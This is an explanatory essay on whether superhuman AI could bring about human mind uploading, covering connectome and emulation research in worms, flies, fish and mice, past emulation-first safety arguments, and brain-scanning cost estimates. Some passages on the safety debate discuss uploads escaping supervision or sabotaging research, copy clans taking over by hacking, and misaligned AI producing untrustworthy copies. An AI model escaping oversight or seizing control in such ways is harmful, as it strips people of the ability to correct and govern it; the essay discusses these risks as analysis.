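# Superhuman AI as the means of achieving human uploading

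## What uploading a brain requires and how far it has got

Mind uploading means copying a particular person's brain into a computer model that then runs as that person, with the same memories and character. Nobody has done this for a person or any animal. The closest neuroscientists have come is partial models of worms, flies and fish. Many writers on the subject now doubt that humans will finish the job themselves. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, including research, to arrive first. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work, to follow. If uploading is possible, they think these systems will do the science that makes it work.

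### Emulation, simulation and upload

The definitions in this field come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of twenty years of progress. A simulation matches what a system does without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it, while an emulation matches it by implementing the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, explains the difference by noting that a jet flies without feathers or flapping, and that a language model can finish a person's sentence without anything like the person's neural machinery.

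The difference between a simulation and an emulation shows when circumstances change. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, compares a weather forecast with an emulator for an old games console. The forecast goes wrong beyond a certain horizon because its approximations are coarser than the weather. The game keeps behaving as it did on the original console because the emulator recreates the hardware's logic. Someone who hopes to be uploaded wants an emulation. But while engineers wrote down the console's logic, nobody knows how detailed a copy must be to reproduce a brain's logic. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that researchers have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

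Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a brain emulation in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). The emulation must cover approximately all the neurons, distinguish types of cell, and follow an accurate connectome, which is the map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. It must also represent each neuron at least as a point, a single unit that sums its inputs and fires, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. The report's website defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full text gives a threshold of 90% of neurons. The discrepancy matters little for now, since no laboratory has recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell.

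That list omits learning. The longer list in Schons's essay adds non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in the wiring that come with activity, and he notes that no existing model has all of these. A model that processed signals but lacked the rules by which synapses change could not learn anything new. It might be useful to a scientist studying a reflex, but it would be a poor way for a person to go on living.

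An upload is an emulation of one particular person, so a model of a human brain in general does not qualify, however large. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI of one researcher's own brain, a scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than the real figure. The model did start from one individual, but if memories lie in the fine pattern of synapses, the scan could not have captured them.

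Even in animals as simple as worms, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals of the same age and sex, according to studies collected in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. It is unclear how these differences affect behaviour.

### Scanning and functionalisation

The field's plan dates from 2008, when Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the images into a software model, and running it. Zanichelli and colleagues reassess progress since then in their survey, sorting the work into recording the activity of living brains, mapping the wiring of dead ones, and building models from both. Uploading requires scanning, which captures the structure of the particular brain, and functionalisation, which finds the rules by which the scanned neurons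 compute and change, so that the scan can be run as a model.

The worm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons, illustrates the limits of a scan on its own. White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after some fifteen years of work, tracing roughly 5,000 chemical synapses largely by hand. Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's article that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a connectome leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, the current it passes, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of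 cells. The spread often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Recordings of neural activity without a wiring map have done no better. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict about 20 to 30 steps of activity, each lasting about 0.7 seconds. If the scaling they observed continued, predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Pooling recordings this way also produces a model of worm activity in general, which doesn't help someone who wants to model a particular worm.

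Physical limits are another reason to keep the tasks apart. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is pessimistic about recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain for the foreseeable future. A dead brain can be chemically fixed and imaged for as long as the work takes. The report therefore recommends learning how structure maps to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying that mapping to scans of larger brains. For a human upload, the rules relating structure to function would come mostly from other brains and the individuality from the scan, and an error in either would spoil the result.

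### Where the animal work stands

The counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the fly maps of 2026 added.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, about ten datasets | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for both sexes, now with the nerve cord | tens of thousands |
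| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | up to a million, about 1% |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | small samples in clinical settings |

The most complete worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It builds on OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, whose simulated nervous system drove the body but received no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm adds that feedback. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons in fine anatomical detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. But Zhao and colleagues could check only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells. They also tuned the synapses until the network's activity looked right, so that match with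 real activity is limited evidence that the model is accurate. The model omits more than half of the nervous system, and no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the animal relies on heavily.

Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used it to build about the simplest model that will run. Each neuron accumulates current, leaks some of it away, fires at a threshold and resets, and every neuron has the same threshold and time constants. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *w* × *s* × *n*, where *n* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome. The sign *s* is +1 if *j* excites and −1 if it inhibits, and *w* is one constant for the whole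 brain, which the team fitted by trial and error.

The model is crude, but it works for some things. When the team activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through several synapses to MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The team then used light to activate, in living flies, the cells the model had identified. Some predictions held and others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. These results are decent evidence that wiring carries information about short sensorimotor pathways, but they reveal little about learning or mood, which the model leaves out.

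In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a flickering image of its brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. Software reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and translates their activity into orders such as "turn" or "go forward". Controllers already trained to imitate a fly's walk then move the legs, and the cycle repeats. Eon Systems concedes that it chose some of these mappings by hand, that the visual activity on screen is somewhat "decorative", and that learning, hormones and internal states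 such as hunger are largely missing.

Critics focused on the controllers. The Preserving Hope essay points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. Eon simulated none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord that turn commands into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a related experiment by Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington. They attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, until it walked. Eon describes a different method, so the experiment does not replicate its fly, but it does show that fly-like walking is no evidence of a fly-like brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus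 suspects that the obvious control, the same setup with randomly connected neurons, might also produce a walking fly. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, acknowledged to The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in their survey that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The field's reference works are not independent of its companies. Shiu, one of the survey's five authors, holds equity in Eon. The survey's contributors include Andregg, Turaga and Patrick Mineault, who opposed the talk of uploaded flies.

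Better maps have appeared since the video. On 8 June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first connectome to join a fly's brain to its nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that local circuits control many of the fly's behaviours more than any central controller does, which makes a brain-only model look even less adequate. On 3 September Janelia and Google released the male counterpart, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents as the largest brain map to date. Within days hobbyists had posted videos of fly connectomes playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had in effect memorised a single track. He regards running such a loop in an intact connectome as an open research problem, though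 the nerve cord data should help. Two complete maps, one of each sex, also do not show how much individual flies vary, and researchers quoted in The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* want many more.

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so microscopes can record activity across most of the brain, though only at about one frame a second and with the head held still. Models of the fish therefore rely more on activity recordings than on wiring. One reproduces how the fish holds its position in a current, well enough to steer a physical robot. Another, by Vishwanathan and colleagues, took its wiring from about 3,000 reconstructed neurons and correctly predicted how different groups of cells respond to eye position. The most promising dataset combines two hours of recordings from over 70,000 neurons with a forthcoming connectome of the same fish. Whole-brain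 tracing was still under way in September 2026, according to a Portuguese-language news report, *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

No full connectome of the mouse brain exists. The largest dense reconstruction, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, covers roughly 0.2% of the brain, and models cover only individual regions. A new method that tags neurons with RNA barcodes has mapped just over 1,000 neurons in one circuit, and its developers describe mapping the whole mouse brain as an eventual goal, according to Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon nonetheless plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Nothing published makes that look likely. In the human sample, proofreaders have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

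Researchers cited by the Allen Institute in May 2026 estimated that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly were three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades away. These estimates are the judgements of people in the field and are not based on a formal model.

### The scenario as a chain of claims

The idea that AI will deliver uploading shortens those decades. It rests on five claims.

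1. Uploading is possible in principle.
2. AGI arrives before human neuroscientists have done the work.
3. AGI speeds up neuroscience by a large factor, including the parts that depend on living tissue.
4. People can trust the uploads that result.
5. People still want them by then.

The first claim is partly philosophical, and better fly models will not settle it. Researchers at the McGovern Institute disagree about it. Ila Fiete thinks that transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible, while Alan Jasanoff doubts that felt experience reduces to simpler processes the way digestion does. The second claim depends on forecasts about AI as much as on neuroscience. The third has some early support, since AI already does most of the neuron tracing and recent methods have cut key error rates tenfold or more. But Preserving Hope describes years of measurements still needed for the fly,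 taken one cell type at a time with a glass electrode in a living neuron.

Millions of people saw the Eon video, and few could have told from it how little of the behaviour came from the brain model. A human upload that talked like its original would be far more persuasive. Brown worries that people could give up their health or their agency to a digital model that is not really them. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist at the same institute, does not think she would be alive in any meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts."

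## From a rival of AI to something AI might deliver

The expectation that AGI will arrive before uploading is fairly new. In the 2000s and early 2010s, many people who worried about machine intelligence saw uploading as a competing way to get it. A computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain would be about as intelligent as that human, so engineers could copy evolution's design without understanding why it worked.

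Bostrom compared the routes to superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide from the same year, lists five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to the guide, Bostrom thought steady progress could bring the scanning, scan interpretation and hardware needed for whole brain emulation within reach by very roughly mid-century.

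Some groups took emulation much more seriously than others. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Emulation was picked by 46% of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from among the most cited AI researchers. The rivalry between emulation and AI mattered mainly to a small community, which also wrote most of the arguments about it.

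### An economy run by copies

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world in which emulation arrives before human-level AI ("em" is short for emulation). *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) summarises the economics. Once renting an emulation costs less than hiring a person for the same work, firms rapidly make more copies, which end up doing almost all paid labour. Employers choose whom to copy, and how to train and tweak the copies, to earn the most money. Hanson estimated that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, and he expected most of them to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today.

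Eth points out that this world depends on emulation arriving long before any other kind of AGI. The cost of emulation must then fall below human wages in most jobs, and the economy must adjust. All of this must happen before anyone, including a large population of emulated engineers, builds an AI that does the work more cheaply. At 1,000 times human speed, those engineers would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, so the age of em could be short.

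Hanson had already argued about the pace of such changes with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and with Carl Shulman, who went on to write several papers on emulation. The debate was about "foom", their word for a sudden runaway in machine intelligence, and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson discussed emulation in "Emulations Go Foom", and Shulman did so in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and "'Evicting' Brain Emulations".

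### The argument for building emulations first

Some people in this circle wanted emulation to come first for safety reasons. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The participants were enthusiasts, but the argument for their view was careful. Salamon set it out in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, and Eth later extended it.

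The main attraction is that an upload starts out with human values. Eth writes that anyone who builds an AI from scratch must learn how to give a machine any chosen goal and must also spell out what people care about, including fairness and happiness. An upload of a compassionate person would already be compassionate, but only if the upload is accurate. Antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences all alter people's mood or judgement, so slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could produce somebody recognisable but altered. Engineers who could not find a rule in the biology would also be tempted to train an artificial network to fill the gap. Each such network would replace a human mechanism with one trained only to perform well, and the resulting upload might behave like the person for half a minute and then drift. Salamon warned that even perfectly scanned emulations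 could alter themselves, and that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast."

Another reason was that psychology and psychiatry have long experience with people and none with alien machines. Eth expects these fields to help screen uploads for antisocial tendencies, and Salamon thought institutions could choose candidates and design rules for them in advance. She also imagined testing the same person repeatedly, restarting from the saved copy each time. However, no psychologist has studied a person whom others can pause, duplicate, reset or run at many times normal speed. Somebody's behavior as an employee is a poor guide to how a thousand copies of that person would behave.

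Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, accepted that an upload's human origin isn't enough to make it trustworthy. He proposed having untrustworthy uploads do research under human supervision, to prevent escape or sabotage. Having people check the work would slow the uploads down, but he argued that research could still speed up a great deal.

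Eth argues that humans would stay in charge, because the world already holds billions of minds of human intelligence and none has managed to take it over, so one more would change little. The brain's tangled architecture would also make it hard for an upload to improve itself quickly, which would give people time to intervene. The comparison fails once uploads can be copied easily. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, argued that evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might solve problems of global coordination, or they might override everybody else's values. Salamon too thought that a clan of copies of one person could take over, by economic means or by hacking, leaving perhaps only one human in charge.

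Finally, emulations could give people more time to work on safety. Salamon imagined an arms race in which one side leads by four years, as she said the United States did with the atomic bomb. If the leader's emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures. The argument depends on that speedup, and a 2026 estimate of the maximum on present-day hardware is about five times human speed, which would turn four years into twenty.

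### One transition or two

Bostrom's objection to building emulations first does not depend on any of this. As Eth reports it, AI designed from scratch will eventually outstrip emulations because it does not have to keep the architecture of a brain, so humanity must go through the dangerous transition to such AI at some point. Building emulations first adds another dangerous transition without removing that one. If AI comes first, emulation can follow, and people face only one dangerous transition.

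The comparison is easy to write down. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe when ordinary humans build powerful AI, *e* the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *b* the chance when emulations and humans together build powerful AI later. Emulation first is safer only if

(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

With invented numbers, if *a* is 20% and *e* is 5%, *b* has to be below about 16%, so emulations would have to cut the risk of building AI by about a fifth just to offset the risk of their own arrival.

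Eth thinks uploads would do better than that. If people chose intelligent and ethical candidates, the team would be faster and more capable than any human team, and if it couldn't build AI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to manage it. This is a fair reason to expect *b* to be lower than *a*, other things being equal, but they might not be. Eth notes that Hanson's economy would be far more competitive than today's, which could lead firms to treat safeguards as luxuries.

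Bostrom also worried about what emulation research would produce along the way. According to the study guide, he pointed out that a project that copied only a few key insights from the brain might produce an AI very unlike a human. Eth calls this neuromorphic AI, and Bostrom considered it the most dangerous of the three kinds. It would be messier than a designed system and so harder to align, meaning harder to make reliably pursue what people want, and it would lack the compassion of a complete copy. Eth draws a J-shaped curve in which an AI's expected safety falls as it becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply once it is close enough to a particular human to have human values.

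This changes the calculation. Suppose a push for emulation produces either emulations or brain-inspired AI, and brain-inspired AI carries a 40% risk. If *b* is an optimistic 10% and the other invented numbers stay the same, the push would have to produce emulations almost four times out of five to be less risky than leaving things alone, which carries a 20% risk.

Nobody knows how to steer research so finely. Salamon named hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three inputs to emulation and acknowledged that all three also speed up brain-like AI. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* concludes that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual, and perhaps safer if laboratories scan brains before they fully understand them. A scan nobody understands would be hard to turn into a rival AI, but it would also be hard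 to run.

### The 2023 proposal

The best-known attempt to revive emulation as a safety plan came from David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad. He proposed a crash programme that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed the plan with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The discussion's organiser said the plan was appealing because it would upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, whereas other plans try to slow AI down or make those researchers more productive.

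Dalrymple began from a standard argument that a scan can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still, too fast for chemicals to diffuse further than across a synapse. Everything else must be electrical, and in living tissue voltages exist only across membranes, so information processing must happen in the membranes and synapses. Dalrymple accepted this but added that membranes contain many kinds of proteins, which turn chemical signals into electrical ones and shape how each neuron fires. A map of the wiring alone would miss them. He estimated a chance of about 70% that these proteins would block the plan, and about 30% that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would.

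He said that with a billion dollars he would fund teams to label the proteins, grow small lumps of human neural tissue called organoids, and train a model that predicts a network's activity from its structure. An organoid is small enough for researchers to record it alive, slice it up, scan it and check whether they can predict the recording from the scan. He would also finish the upload of the worm. The full programme would cost far more, about $120 billion for microscopes alone by his quick calculation.

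Another participant thought projects were most likely to fail because teams would never complete the loop from living tissue to scan to simulation and back, rather than because of a missing protein. Teams might instead keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data. AI could speed up many of the steps, but in 2023 the participants doubted that it could identify what kind of data researchers had failed to collect.

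The most damaging doubt was about learning. Dalrymple expected that uploads made by any method he knew of would probably be unable to form memories. Readers argued in the comments over how much such a frozen upload could do. One suggested that a mathematics olympiad medallist uploaded on the way into the exam might still do well. Another agreed that this was possible, since much of the learning happens in the months of study beforehand, but replied that human researchers are valuable because they can work things out over weeks. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten, this reader said, would know a great deal of string theory but could not write his next paper. Frozen uploads would be useful if people could cut hard research into short, separate pieces of thinking, but Dalrymple was unsure whether they could. He also didn't think uploading would save the world even if the learning problem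 were solved, which was part of why he was no longer pursuing it.

Readers also disagreed about whether fast human researchers would be enough to make AI safe, and uploading would not settle that disagreement. One thought that a community of unenhanced researchers could do it in a hundred years. Another expected that, at the end of the century, the same community would settle on a plausible but wrong answer and everyone would die as a result.

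### Why emulations would probably miss the transition

By 2026 the argument had moved from whether emulations would be safe to whether they would arrive in time. A forum memo from that year, written with help from an AI model, makes the sceptical case. Its writer expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before human neuroscientists could upload anybody. Even with AGI's help, a human upload would probably take at least another year. By then the transition, in which AI overtakes people and takes over most research, might be largely over.

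If uploads did arrive in that period, the usual hope is to copy people whom everybody trusts and have them supervise AI or do safety research. The writer objects that scanning would kill the volunteer, that each copy would cost far more to run than a human salary, and that an upload with slightly wrong biochemistry could be, in effect, drunk or insane. Uploads might also be harder to trust than language models. Developers can inspect a language model's internal states and have spent years testing such models, while even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent in circumstances no human has ever faced. This last point is weaker than it looks, because reading a system's internal states is far from understanding them, but the objections about timing and cost don't depend on it.

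A more modest idea is for AI developers to study an upload as a reference for human values. This would need fewer copies, but one person's values may not represent anyone else's, and each additional upload requires another person's death. Developers can interview living people without anyone dying, and language models already contain a detailed picture of human moral reasoning. An upload would add the most by showing what people would come to believe after long reflection, but it would also be least reliable there, since nobody could easily check how its beliefs ought to develop over years.

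Enhancing an upload until it becomes a superintelligence with human values is no more promising. It would require everyone else to stop improving AI systems that were already more capable and easier to modify. And if a common drug can change someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could change it far more.

The memo also estimates what spending money on emulation now would achieve. If AGI is five years away, the field would spend perhaps $250 million by then, and an extra $100 million would make up about 30% of the enlarged total. The writer guesses that all this work would shorten the uploading effort after AGI by one month, because AI would quickly redo most of it. The extra $100 million would therefore save about 0.3 months. Other dates for AGI give between 0.1 and 0.3 months. The one-month figure is a judgement with no data behind it, and the estimated saving is proportional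 to it.

The exception is a world that halts AI development. If governments agreed to a lasting worldwide stop after AI had become good enough to help with the science, there might be time to finish uploads and use them. Saving a few days would matter only if the halt collapsed during those days. If the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and uploads take *T* months, finishing *Δ* months sooner helps with a probability of about *h* × *Δ* × e^(−*hT*), which is largest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* = 12 and *Δ* = 0.3, the maximum is 0.9%, but the writer considers 0.3% more realistic.

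The memo then gives a 1% chance that the world both coordinates on a halt and finds uploads useful, and supposes that having them in time would, in that case, cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying its estimates together implies that $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. Almost every input is a guess. Someone who thinks a halt is ten times as likely would estimate ten times the benefit, and if the halt were completely secure, getting uploads sooner would not matter.

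### Partial progress helps AI developers

Opponents of emulation research reply more harshly to those who want to fund it, arguing that the work could do harm long before it does any good. On the way to a complete emulation, laboratories will learn to reproduce single neurons over long periods, patches of cortex, and the rules by which synapses change. AI companies are better placed than anyone to use these pieces. A project that stopped short of a faithful human emulation would have sped up AI without delivering the human values that justified it. Leaving out the learning rules avoids this but produces the frozen emulation that Dalrymple's critics thought useless. Keeping the project secret would require a large organisation to prevent leaks for many years. Some companies already want the pieces. Flourish, a startup with a reported $500 million in funding, plans to collect neural data in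 search of the brain's "core algorithm".

How much this should worry anyone depends on how useful neuroscience is to AI. The memo's review of the main advances in machine learning found that few owed much to the study of the brain, and none of the recent ones did. On that record, $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Opponents answer that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience because there has been little worth taking, and that a project close to success would offer them more. Both can be right, since a modest budget today probably does little harm or good, while a crash programme on the scale of Dalrymple's would carry a real risk of speeding up AI.

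### What changes when AI comes first

Salamon briefly raised a third possible sequence, in which a partly controlled AGI builds emulations, which then help build something more advanced. This would preserve some of the safety argument, but only if AI development paused until the uploads had been made and tested.

Without that pause, the older arguments lose their basis. Hanson's economy depends on emulations being the cheapest minds for hire, but once AGI exists, AI sets the price of intellectual work. The safety plans need uploads to be available while people are still deciding how to build powerful AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Uploading might be part of that progress, but the AI systems doing the research would already exist, with whatever goals their developers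 had managed to give them.

The value of an upload then depends on the AI's goals. People have little reason to trust copies of themselves made by a misaligned AI, and those copies would come too late to correct it. If the AI is aligned, nobody needs uploads to keep it safe, and the reasons for wanting one are personal.

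## Scanning a whole human brain

Uploading a brain requires a scan that shows individual synapses. A human brain has about 170 trillion of them, and telling them apart takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres, several thousand times smaller than the width of a hair. Teams have imaged cubic-millimetre samples of mouse and human cortex in this detail. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, and a human brain is about 1.2 million.

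Superhuman AI could take over some of this work almost entirely. The rest consists of chemical and mechanical steps, which it could organise better but could not skip.

### From tissue to map

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Chemicals harden the tissue and hold its fine structure in place | Physical |
| Slice | Blades cut the brain into blocks or ultrathin sections | Physical |
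| Expand | A gel swells the tissue (in expansion microscopy only) | Physical |
| Stain | Dyes or antibodies make membranes or chosen proteins visible | Physical, though AI can help choose what to stain |
| Image | Microscopes photograph every section or block | Physical, though AI can make each machine faster |
| Align | Software joins the images into one volume | Thinking |
| Trace | Software follows each neuron through the volume | Thinking |
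| Proofread | People find and correct the tracing errors | Thinking |

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple listed these jobs in the order he expected AI to speed them up. Image analysis came first because deep learning has been accelerating it since 2017. Microscopes that aim their light or electrons where they will gather the most information came later, followed by the engineering of the microscopes and the sample-handling machines. He put manufacturing, repairing and replacing the equipment last because that would take something close to a superintelligence that can run a fleet of robots without people.

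The sceptical 2026 forum memo also includes estimates of how long the chemistry takes, in appendices that an AI model mostly wrote. Setting a block of tissue in gel takes about 12 hours, loosening its proteins 4, swelling it 2, and setting and swelling it again another 12. Robots can process thousands of blocks side by side, but intelligence alone cannot make a gel set faster, and the memo's minimum for chemical preparation is several weeks. Beyond that, finishing in three months instead of a year takes four times as many microscopes, workers and rooms.

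### Electrons or light

The complete connectomes of the worm and the fly came from electron microscopes, which resolve more detail than tracing requires but need very thin samples. A human brain would yield perhaps 30 to 40 million sections, each about 30 nanometres thick, and sections fold, tear, stain unevenly or go missing. One automated system can collect over 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024). At that pace, a single machine would need more than eight years just to slice a mouse brain, although wider blades would help.

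Electron microscopy also reveals very little chemistry. Two synapses can look identical but carry different receptors, the proteins that respond to a chemical signal. Researchers can attach visible tags to particular proteins, but only to one or two kinds of protein per section.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells 16 to 24 times in each direction. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes then mark chosen proteins, four to six in each round of staining and about 20 over several rounds. The gel can distort tissue over long distances or get damaged in handling, and the edges of cells don't always show up clearly. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians would still have to cut it up.

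Twenty may be too few to cover the membrane proteins that worried Dalrymple, who expected at least dozens of very different kinds to matter and feared that fluorescence could not tell enough of them apart. He thought researchers could repeatedly wash out one set of tags and apply another, if the sample survives the washing. They could also build tags from several dyes joined together, so that each protein shows up as a small colour code, though he was unsure of the chemistry. Expansion is still improving. *Thousandfold Expansion Microscopy* (Del Valle Batalla, 2026) describes a June preprint in which researchers swelled samples more than 1,000 times, potentially enough to see single building blocks of a protein. If that factor applies to each dimension, a one-millimetre block would swell to a metre, so the technique suits small samples far better than whole brains.

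AI might help researchers work around the shortage of tags. If a synapse's size and its cell's shape reliably predict its receptors, researchers could stain samples from every brain area, use AI to learn the relationship, and scan the rest of the brain for shape alone. Dalrymple called this a kind of "Rosetta stone" and noted that testing the idea still requires staining the receptors first. If it works, researchers could scan with X-rays from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright beams. X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons, but they can distinguish very few kinds of tag. Dalrymple estimated that the scan would take 3,000 years on one beamline, or ten years on 300 beamlines, at a cost of about $3 billion. Collins had estimated about one year for the same job. Dalrymple attributed part of the gap to the resolution each assumed and part to optimism about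 future improvements. The scanning time remains very uncertain.

The scan destroys the brain, so if researchers learned afterwards that they had left out an important protein marker, they could not go back and add it. This is the main reason to test the entire process on whole mouse brains first, however good the AI that designs it.

### How many microscopes

The estimates below show how many years a single microscope would need to image one human brain.

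| Method and source | Microscope-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons, Collins and colleagues | 3.6 million | A system of six microscopes that imaged a cubic millimetre in six months |
| Electrons, Collins and colleagues | 1.05 million | A multi-beam machine that imaged a cubic millimetre in 326 days |
| Electrons, Collins and colleagues | 333,000 | Projected speed of a newer design |
| Electrons, the 2026 memo | 190,000 | Projected speed, with coarser pixels |
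| Expansion, Dalrymple | 6 million | A rough speed for one light microscope |
| Expansion, the 2026 memo | 900,000 | Published speed on a tiny sample |
| Expansion, the 2026 memo | 16,000 | The same method with optics 56 times faster |

The memo scales its electron microscopy estimate up from the mouse brain. A volume of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes 10 nanometres wide, and a machine that images 200 million cubes a second would need about 80 years to scan them all. The human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take the same machine roughly 190,000 years. The memo describes the mouse scan as though 20 machines had already done it in four years, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The four-year figure is a projection, similar to the one in a 2023 plan to run 20 electron microscopes for about five years.

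The memo's number is lower than the lowest from Collins and colleagues only because the memo uses bigger cubes, each holding about 1.7 times as much tissue. The two calculations assume nearly the same imaging speed. The machines that have finished imaging a cubic millimetre were several times slower than that.

The memo bases its expansion microscopy estimate on LICONN, a method whose developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster light microscopes already collect data at 56 times that rate, though at too coarse a resolution for dense tracing. With their speed, a one-year scan would take about 16,000 microscopes, assuming engineers can combine the fast optics with the fine sample preparation, which no one has yet done. Dalrymple's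 estimate, from which he derived his $120 billion figure, is hundreds of times higher, mostly because he assumed a much slower microscope.

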